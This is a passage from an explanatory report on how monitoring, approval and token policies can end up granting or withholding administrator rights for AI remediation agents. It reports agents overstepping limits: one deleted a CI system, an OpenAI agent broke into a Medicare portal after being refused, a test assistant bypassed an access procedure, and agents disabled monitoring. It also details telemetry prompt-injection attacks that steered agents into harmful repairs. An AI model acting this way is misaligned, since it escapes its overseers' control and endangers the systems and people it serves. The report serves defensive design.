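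A reviewer that catches most harmful requests may still not be enough against an agent that keeps trying. If the reviewer misses 10% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an agent that submits ten versions has a 65% chance of getting one through. Claude Code therefore hands the decision to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the run if no one is available. In the same example, limiting the agent to three attempts would lower its chance to 27%.

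Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled auto-review, and that it can't protect against a model that hides its intentions or does harm inside the sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include the shop's database. A reviewer model could be useful there if it can refuse a request but not grant one. It would stop some bad requests before they woke anyone, and a policy or a person would decide on the rest.

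### Letting the agent propose and another identity apply

An organization can also separate duties by giving the agent no right to make the change at all. HelixML, which makes software for running agents, chose this after an accident it recounts in *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (2026). While waiting for a flight to take off, the writer gave Claude Code direct access to the company's production cluster. By the time the plane reached 10,000 feet, the agent had deleted the system that builds and tests HelixML's software. The writer spent half the flight rebuilding it and asking colleagues to send secrets over WhatsApp.

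HelixML's agent now has no access to the cluster. It can only propose edits to the files that describe how the cluster should be set up, by opening a pull request that other people can read before accepting. Once a person merges the request, a program called Flux uses its own credentials to change the cluster to match the files. When a 4 a.m. alert warned that a disk would fill within four days, the agent proposed enlarging the disk from 8 to 20 gigabytes. A person merged the one-line change, and the disk grew without downtime.

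In this arrangement, the reviewer sees the exact edit that Flux will apply, and the file's history shows how to reverse it. But the agent's proposal also included a command for the reviewer to run by hand if the edit didn't work. That command, written by the agent, would run with the reviewer's own administrator rights. HelixML blames the accident on a credential that could both resize a disk and delete whole parts of the cluster. Kubernetes, which manages the cluster, can grant those permissions separately, so a narrower role might also have prevented the accident.

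The writer reviews a one-line change in about ten seconds. After the agent has handled 50 disk repairs correctly, HelixML plans to automatically merge any proposal that changes only a disk's size. Meta already does something like this on a large scale, according to *RADAR at Meta* (2026). Its system has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and accepted more than 331,000. The accepted changes have one-fiftieth the production incident rate of human-reviewed code, but they were probably safer to begin with, since the system grades changes by risk.

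HelixML's one reported success is a small repair, and the report comes from the company that sells the product. The company also admits that a pull request is of little use if nobody reviews it promptly, or if the disk will fill in 20 minutes instead of four days.

### When an outage costs more every minute

An hour's wait for an engineer may cost the shop more than a bad repair would, which is the main argument for letting the agent act alone. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *k* the share of harmful requests the approver catches, and *L* the loss from a harmful change. If the outage costs *c* a minute and the approver takes *d* minutes, waiting is worthwhile when

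*p* × *k* × *L* > *c* × *d*.

Suppose the outage costs $500 a minute and the engineer needs 15 minutes, so waiting for her costs $7,500. If the agent requests a privilege that could destroy a database worth $1 million, and 2% of such requests are harmful, an engineer who catches 90% of them prevents an expected loss of $18,000, which justifies the wait. An engineer who catches 13.6%, like the paid testers, prevents an expected loss of only $2,720, which is less than the cost of waiting. Even then, the agent shouldn't get the privilege without approval. The shop should give the engineer better evidence or take the privilege off the emergency list.

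For the connection limit repair, by contrast, the worst mistake might cost only $5,000 because of the bounds in the sample grant. Waiting for approval would then cost more than it could save, even if the approver never made a mistake. A fixed policy should approve this repair, and people should review it the next day.

That meets much of the need for speed, because many emergency repairs restore something to an earlier state: the last approved setting, the previous version of a program, or a server that was running an hour ago. But a reversible repair can still do harm if an agent repeats it all night, so the policy should also limit how often it applies. (The next section covers attackers who trigger such repairs with false alerts.)

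Reviewing actions afterwards works badly when they can't be undone. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that shows an agent what it has changed after each command and leaves it to undo any damage. With this system, 35.3% of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% with Caper. On another set of tasks, it left slightly more harm than no approval at all, which they attribute to the agent sending credentials that nobody could then take back.

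In some emergencies, the shop has no prepared repair and every option is risky. An agent acting alone might save the shop an hour, or it might turn an outage into a permanent loss. Nobody knows *p* for a fault nobody has seen before, so the shop should wait for a person.

### When nobody answers

If the engineer doesn't reply, the request should fail. If silence counted as approval, the agent could get access to the database just because the engineer's phone was dead. OpenAI similarly plans to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, so that silence reduces the agent's power.

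After five minutes the system should page the next person on the list. Meanwhile, the agent can do what its ordinary privileges allow, such as restarting checkout and collecting the database's records for whoever responds. A longer wait should never lead to a weaker check, because an attacker could then get the weaker check by keeping the engineer's phone busy. If the reviewer model is down, its requests should go to a person.

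If the token service fails, the agent can't get an emergency grant. Its ordinary tokens also expire within minutes, so it soon can't restart checkout either. An engineer can use the offline credential described earlier, but giving the agent a similar one would create a standing privilege. The shop could instead give the database servers a small fixed program that can only restore the last approved limit from a local copy. An engineer could start this program without a token.

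The approval page may fail at the same time if it needs a login from the token service, and the paging program may fail too if it runs on the broken cluster. The shop can find such dependencies by switching off the token service in a test environment and asking the engineer on duty to approve a repair.

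## How can automated monitoring end up giving agents administrator rights?

The shop's fixed policy lets the remediation agent restore the connection limit only while an incident is open. At two in the morning, monitoring software usually opens the incident. It collects measurements from the shop's programs and raises an alert when one crosses a threshold. Anything that can set off an alert, including a stranger, a badly chosen threshold or the agent itself, can therefore influence what the agent is allowed to do.

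### From a measurement to a privilege

Suppose the shop goes further and lets the severity of an alert choose the agent's role.

| Step | On the night the payments stop | What can influence it | Does it add authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 340 payments fail in a minute | Customers, attackers, the agent's own restarts | No |
| Alert | A rule fires above 100 failures a minute | Whoever wrote the rule | No |
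| Severity | The rule labels the alert "critical" | Whoever wrote the rule | No |
| Role | "Critical" gives the agent the database administrator role | Whoever matched severities to roles | Yes |
| Action | The agent raises the limit and restarts the servers | The agent and the text it reads | Only if the role can create accounts or change access |

An engineer decides on the grant when she matches alert severities to roles, perhaps a year before the alert fires, and nobody decides again when it does. In the meantime, a colleague may lower the threshold from 100 failures to 50 to get earlier warnings, without realizing that this also makes administrator grants more frequent. If an alert can lead to privileges, a change to its threshold needs the same review as a change to a role.

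This path can give an agent too much authority in at least six ways.

### Administrator rights for the next, unknown fault

One way is to give the agent administrator rights permanently, so that no alert has to add privileges. An engineer can plausibly argue that monitoring will call the agent to faults nobody has foreseen, so any list of privileges will eventually omit one it needs. The engineer grants full rights after the agent has repeatedly found a fault it couldn't repair.

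The possibility of an unknown fault can be used to justify giving an agent any privilege. Michael Scott of Immuta says in his Help Net Security interview that an agent shouldn't keep broad access just because it might need it again. An agent's judgement is also least tested on unforeseen faults. To find the cause of such a fault, the agent mostly needs broad read access, and it doesn't need permission to make changes until it knows what to change.

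Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent lets customers follow this approach. It has two permission levels, Reader and Privileged, described earlier. A separate setting, the run mode, determines whether the agent asks for approval (Review) or acts directly (Autonomous). Microsoft advises starting with Reader and Review, then moving to Privileged and Review, and using Privileged and Autonomous only for narrow, trusted kinds of incident.

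A demonstration on 10 April 2026 shows why customers may be tempted to skip ahead. Its author gave one service too little processor time to start. A "Sev1" alert fired within five minutes, and the agent found the cause, fixed it and checked the result in about eight minutes without human help. Microsoft cites industry reports that such repairs take 30 to 120 minutes when done manually.

The agent also found three other workloads that were short of processor time, including a database, and changed their settings too. Those changes may well have been useful, but the alert was about one service, and the agent could change the others because its permissions covered more than that service. The author says those permissions were broader than he would recommend as a default for production. The agent had them before the alert, so in this case monitoring triggered the use of its authority but didn't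 expand it.

Kubernaut automates repairs on Kubernetes clusters. According to its *Security & RBAC*, the agent that investigates a fault can read almost everything in the cluster but can't change it, and prepared workflows make the repairs under a different account. This is a good division, but the agent's read access includes the cluster's stored secrets, one of which might be an administrator's password. Intruders at Hugging Face gained wider access by reading a secret of this kind.

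The account that runs the repairs is less restricted. In many installations, every workflow runs by default under one account with the broadest role in the system. That account can alter any workload, start and delete containers, rewrite secrets and change network rules. Even a workflow that only restarts checkout gets all these permissions. Since version 1.2, whoever writes a workflow can name a dedicated account with only the permissions it needs, but if that field is left blank, the workflow uses the default account.

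Kubernaut also has a setting that attaches up to 64 existing roles to the investigating agent. The documentation warns that any role with write access creates a path to higher privileges, and advises customers to restrict who can edit the setting. An engineer frustrated that the agent can diagnose problems but not repair them could give it administrator rights by adding one line to this setting.

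### A refusal treated as a fault

Remediation software often retries a failed step. This makes sense after a timeout, since the network may have recovered, but it is dangerous when a permission check refused the step. If the software treats both failures the same way and has a list of roles to try, it may repeat the refused request as an operator and then as an administrator. Each refusal then leads to more authority, so the access rules delay the agent but don't stop it.

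Permission limits and technical faults are easy to confuse because both can cause refusals. In an example from Kubernaut's documentation, a repair run through the automation tool Ansible normally gets a token that lasts an hour, but a lower limit on the cluster can shorten it without raising an error. The repair then starts getting authentication failures partway through. The solution is to correct the token's lifetime, which a stronger role wouldn't do. Kubernaut issues a warning event so that people can find the cause.

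Azure SRE Agent's "Grant permissions" button also answers a refusal with stronger credentials, but only when a person clicks it.

An Australian case shows why an agent's refused request for access deserves attention. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that public models usually have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, says the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

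Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the portal itself had also denied the agent some information before the agent broke in.

In The Indian Express, Chetan Arora of Monash University argues that OpenAI's system should have treated a denial followed by a different attempt as "a red flag, not routine background noise". But OpenAI discovered the breach only in August, in a review of old runs, and told Australia on 10 September. The government had also missed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

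Neither Australian agency was well placed to see the pattern. In September, Marles thought the agent's contacts with other government sites, including the Institute's, had been "entirely normal". The Institute could see little more than a refusal that had worked, and Medicare had no record of that refusal. OpenAI had both halves of the pattern in the agent's transcript. Its head of strategy, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), an alarm sounds if the models use the internet in an unexpected way. Kwon said this monitoring had enabled OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours.

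The Medicare agent had to find a flaw to get past the refusal, and no monitoring system gave it any authority. If software automatically assigned a stronger role after a refusal, an agent would not need to find a flaw.

An agent that mistypes a file name and tries again is doing its job, and alarms for such retries would soon wear out whoever receives them. After a refusal, the shop could let its agent stop, use a fallback named in its instructions, or ask for a grant. If the agent instead tries to reach the same data or make the same change through another account or route, the monitor should pause the run.

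Agents may also bypass a procedure before anyone has refused them. Vuppala's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions itself. This is one developer's anecdote, but absent owners and deadlines are normal during an outage.

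### Severity measures the damage, not the repair

A severity label indicates how badly customers are affected and how quickly someone should respond. It gives very little information about which privileges the repair requires. An outage that stops payments gets the highest severity, yet the repair changes one setting and restarts four servers. A slowly filling disk may produce only a warning, although the repair could involve deleting files.

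If the agent gets the administrator role whenever severity is "critical", it has the most power when the shop's staff have the least time to watch it. An outsider can also raise the severity easily, since somebody who can make 20 requests fail can often make 2,000 fail. Under this rule, the extra failures would give the agent a stronger role.

An engineer may mark the alert for a nagging fault as critical just to get a faster response, because critical alerts wake somebody. The critical label also gives the agent administrator rights.

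The alert should instead be tied to a specific repair. An alert such as "Connection limit below its approved value" can allow the agent to request the repair "restore the connection limit", whether the alert is critical or minor. Severity can still determine whom to wake and how soon.

### Grants that last as long as the alert

If a system renews an agent's grant each time it finds the related alert open, the agent can keep its privileges after the repair is complete, because an open alert doesn't always mean the work is unfinished. The engineer may have gone back to bed without closing the alert, a second fault may have kept the same measurement high, or the threshold may be so low that the alert rarely clears.

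Some invented but plausible figures show how much this matters. Suppose the shop has 200 alerts a day and 5% of them trigger a grant, which makes 10 grants. If each lasts an hour, agents hold elevated privileges for 10 hours a day in total. If each lasts until its alert closes, and alerts take six hours to close on average, the total is 60 hours. The average number of elevated agents at any moment is

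grants per day × hours per grant ÷ 24.

| | One-hour grants | Grants that last until the alert closes |
|---|---|---|
| Elevated hours a day | 10 | 60 |
| Elevated agents at any moment, on average | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Share of the time with at least one | 34% | 92% |

(The last row assumes that alerts arrive independently of each other and that each grant goes to a different agent or run.)

An attacker who plants a line in the logs at a random moment will usually find no agent with administrator rights to mislead if grants last one hour, but will nearly always find one with the longer grants. The shop would still describe these privileges as temporary, even though at least one agent would hold them almost all the time.

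The six-hour average can also hide alerts that stay open much longer. If nine alerts close after an hour and the tenth is forgotten for 51 hours, the average is still six hours, but that one alert accounts for 85% of the elevated time. If 1% of grants never ended, the shop would gain one permanently elevated run every ten days.

An agent can unintentionally keep its own alert open. Suppose it wrongly concludes that checkout needs regular restarts. Each restart interrupts a few hundred payments, which the monitor counts as failures. The alert stays open, the system renews the agent's administrator rights, and the agent responds to the new failures by restarting checkout again. To an observer, the agent appears to be working hard to fix a persistent fault.

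This can happen without the agent wanting more access, but an agent that did want it could easily cause it on purpose. In either case, the monitor should compare the times of the failures with the times of the agent's actions in the audit trail. If the failures cluster just after the restarts, the simplest test is to pause the agent for ten minutes and see whether the failures stop.

A separate program should also check whether a repair has worked, rather than relying on the agent's own report. Kubernaut has such a program, which runs under its own account and checks whether the alert has cleared and the affected containers are healthy. This doesn't solve the restart problem by itself, because the agent is keeping that alert open.

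### When a stranger can set off the alert

A monitor that can grant privileges can become a confused deputy, as the Tymshare compiler did. If the monitor makes the remediation agent a database administrator when enough payments fail, a stranger who has no authority to grant that role can trigger the grant by making payments fail.

Checking who sent the alert doesn't prevent this. Kubernaut accepts alerts only from programs with a valid token and permission to report faults, which stops a stranger from submitting an invented alert directly. But if the stranger sends thousands of bad requests to the shop's website, the monitoring program will report the resulting errors with valid credentials.

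The best evidence on false measurements comes from *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026), which tested whether an outsider could steer remediation agents through telemetry (the logs, measurements and request records that these agents read). The outsider knew nothing about the agent and could use only the public side of the website, sending faulty requests that the system would record as errors. Some of those requests contained a false explanation of the errors and a harmful "repair".

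The experiments ran two kinds of agent, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three test applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site. The three harmful repairs were installing software from an untrusted source, returning to an old version with known weaknesses, and weakening a security setting. Each of the 36 combinations of application, agent, model and repair was run five times. The applications had no real fault. The attack itself produced web errors, and more than 100 within a minute set off the alert that started the agent.

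The agents chose the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials.

| Condition | Trials in which the agent chose the harmful repair |
|---|---|
| Social network | 97% |
| Shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking site | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |

The hotel site did better largely by accident, because the only outside text that reached its telemetry was in web addresses, and encoding those addresses garbled the message. Pasquini and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each attack had succeeded. They checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found no mistakes.

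Standard prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, never succeeded when used in place of the false diagnosis, and the agents often recognised them as malicious. The false diagnosis worked because it gave the agent the cause and remedy it was looking for. Two commercial-grade detectors for planted instructions missed every message containing the false diagnosis, and a third detector missed 85% of them.

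Several agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details they had looked up, such as the exact version of the web server. An engineer asked to approve the repair would have seen an outsider's advice alongside an accurate description of her system.

Having agents inspect the systems on a schedule instead of waiting for an alert didn't help much. In a smaller test of this approach, 11 of 15 attacks succeeded. In an extended version, Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the same method could lead an agent to sabotage a database or overlook a real fault, but they concentrated on repairs that weaken security.

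AIOpsShield, a proposed defence, removes outsiders' words from telemetry before the agent reads it. During setup, it sends marked requests to the application and records every place where the mark appears in the logs. It then builds templates that replace the text in those places with neutral labels, such as a numbered user name, though people can still read the original text. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one visitor caused many errors.

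None of the attacks succeeded when repeated with AIOpsShield in place. The filter had little effect on ordinary work. On 12 ordinary tasks, each run three times, an agent succeeded 17 times with the filter and 18 times without it. The filter fails if setup misses a place where outsiders can write, or if a log entry has no regular structure. It also doesn't filter text that arrives another way, such as through a malicious tool.

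AIOpsShield removes the text an outsider writes but not the errors he causes, so he can still trigger an alert. If an organization assigns agent roles based on alerts and relies on this filter alone, the agent would ignore the outsider's advice, but he could still cause it to receive administrator rights whenever he likes.

The study didn't test that arrangement. Its agents could already run commands on the systems, so it measured how often they chose a harmful repair, not whether they gained privileges. The models it tested are also old, and the newer one resisted better. Current models may do better still, but an attacker can try as many times as they like.

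### Google's alert for a sensitive grant

Google Cloud raises an alert when an agent gives someone a powerful role. Google Cloud's *Persistence* documentation rates the alert as medium or high severity, depending on the role's sensitivity. The alert identifies the agent and lists the roles it added. In the sample record, an agent makes a person's account an administrator of the project's stored secrets. Google classes this mainly as persistence, meaning a way to keep access, because the new role can outlast the agent.

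The alert reports a role after the agent has granted it, so it can shorten the misuse but not prevent it. Google describes it as covering grants that an AI agent makes, so it would apparently not fire if an ordinary monitoring program gave the agent an administrator role. The shop needs a second rule that reports every sensitive role an agent *receives*, no matter who or what granted it.

### Which of the failures have happened?

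No publicly reported incident seems to show a monitoring system that itself promoted an agent to administrator. This is only mildly reassuring, because the public would hear of such a grant only if the company noticed it, recognised it as a mistake and chose to publish it.

| Failure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Permanent administrator rights for unknown faults | Products offer broad standing rights, and Microsoft used them in a demonstration; no reported harm from this exact reasoning |
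| A refusal retried with a stronger role | Inferred from design; the Medicare agent found another route without a stronger role |
| Severity selects the role | Inferred from design |
| Renewal while the alert stays open | Inferred from design |
| The agent keeps its own alert open | Inferred from design |
| The monitor as confused deputy | False telemetry steered agents in the tests by Pasquini and colleagues; no test included a monitor that grants rights |

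The PocketOS and HelixML accidents show what can happen when an agent has broad access, but in both cases a person had left that access in place, and no alert was involved.

Such failures may also be rare for now because many companies don't let agents make repairs. An executive at the security company Mondoo writes in TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities* that many teams restrict agents to recommendations or low-risk systems. He sells remediation software and regards this caution as an obstacle, so he has little reason to exaggerate it. The inferred failures will become more likely as companies become less cautious.

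Better evidence would be easy to collect. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* (2026) reports on a survey of agents in IT operations. The survey asks developers to publish how often agents break through their controls, how they respond to hostile text, and how completely their changes can be reversed. Most current tests don't measure these. A test of systems that grant access in response to alerts could also measure how many hours of elevated access result from false alerts.

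### Monitors that can only take authority away

The most useful rule is that a monitor may automatically reduce an agent's authority but never increase it. Monitors raise false alarms, and outsiders can trigger some of them. Under this rule, a false alarm may interrupt a repair, but it cannot give an agent control of the database.

Kubernaut's "shadow agent" works in the permitted direction because it never grants anything. This second model checks what the investigating agent reads for planted instructions. Before a repair is chosen, it also reviews the whole investigation, in case several harmless-looking pieces combine into a malicious one. It cancels a suspicious investigation in its enforcing mode and only records a warning in its other mode.

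The rule still allows the fast repair that the previous section recommended, provided that detection, approval and action have separate identities. The monitor's account can open an incident and suspend a run, but only the token service can approve a grant. The agent makes the repair under its own temporary credential. For the connection limit, the token service also has to read the current and approved values directly from the database. If its policy approved every request that came with an open alert, the monitor would in effect be granting the privilege, even with separate accounts.

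The survey that Help Net Security describes recommends a similar separation and also recommends introducing approved changes in stages so that they can be reversed.

Repairs should come from the short list of emergency operations that people chose in advance, and somebody has to keep the links between alerts and repairs up to date. *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a practitioner's guide, proposes a table with a row for each workflow. Each row records how freely the AI may take each kind of action, who is accountable, where a person can step in, what risk remains, and when the decision expires or needs review. The shop could add a row for each alert that can lead to a grant and reopen that row whenever the threshold changes.

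The shop should also cap the number of agents with elevated rights at any one time, because ten grants that are each reasonable can together give agents too much access. The cap is practical only if grants are short. If alerts arrive independently, a limit of three agents would block about one request in 125 with the one-hour grants above, but more than one in four with grants that average six hours, and the engineers would soon raise the limit.

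Real alerts arrive in bursts, so the cap will often take effect during a large outage. This is partly intended, because a person should know when many agents request emergency rights at once. But an attacker could fill all three slots with false alerts, leaving none for the real repair, so the shop can keep a fourth slot for requests that an engineer approves herself.

### When a cut makes the outage worse

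Cutting an agent's access automatically can turn a small fault into a large one. If a monitor suspends the remediation agent while a database server is out of service, the server may stay out of service. Google warns that responding to its alert might affect operations, and that anything that relies on a deleted service account loses access. An attacker may even want the agent suspended. The survey reported by Help Net Security describes attacks that flood an agent's reference documents with material that makes it refuse to work, so that repairs stall when the company most needs them. Text that triggers the shadow agent could have the same effect.

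Whether a cut is worth the risk depends on how much damage the agent could do. Suppose a mistaken cut delays the repair by 15 minutes, which costs the shop $7,500 at the earlier rate of $500 a minute. If the agent could destroy a database worth $1 million, and the cut would prevent that, cutting pays off once the chance that the agent is out of control exceeds 0.75%, so a fairly weak signal is enough. If the agent holds only the narrow grant for the connection limit, whose worst outcome costs $5,000, the cut costs more than it could save. The monitor should then leave the grant alone and page an engineer. Narrow grants reduce both the need for automatic cuts and the damage when the monitor fails to make a cut it should have made.

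The monitor can also cut access without deleting an account. It can first block new grants and renewals, then end the suspicious run's temporary privileges, except for the few minutes of clean-up that the sample grant allows.

The monitor can safely end every emergency grant at once if it leaves time for this clean-up, because the agents fall back to their ordinary privileges. Removing those privileges too would stop all hundred runs, including the ones that keep checkout going, so the monitor should page a person first. It should act alone only if nobody answers and the signs are severe, much as OpenAI plans to do with its evaluations.

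The monitor may also stop reporting, either because it failed along with everything else or because an agent disabled it, which OpenAI found its own agents could do. Monitoring often breaks during a real outage, so the shop shouldn't cut off a repair only because the monitor has stopped reporting. But until the measurements return, the token service should issue new emergency grants only with a person's approval, and the grants already open should end at their set times.
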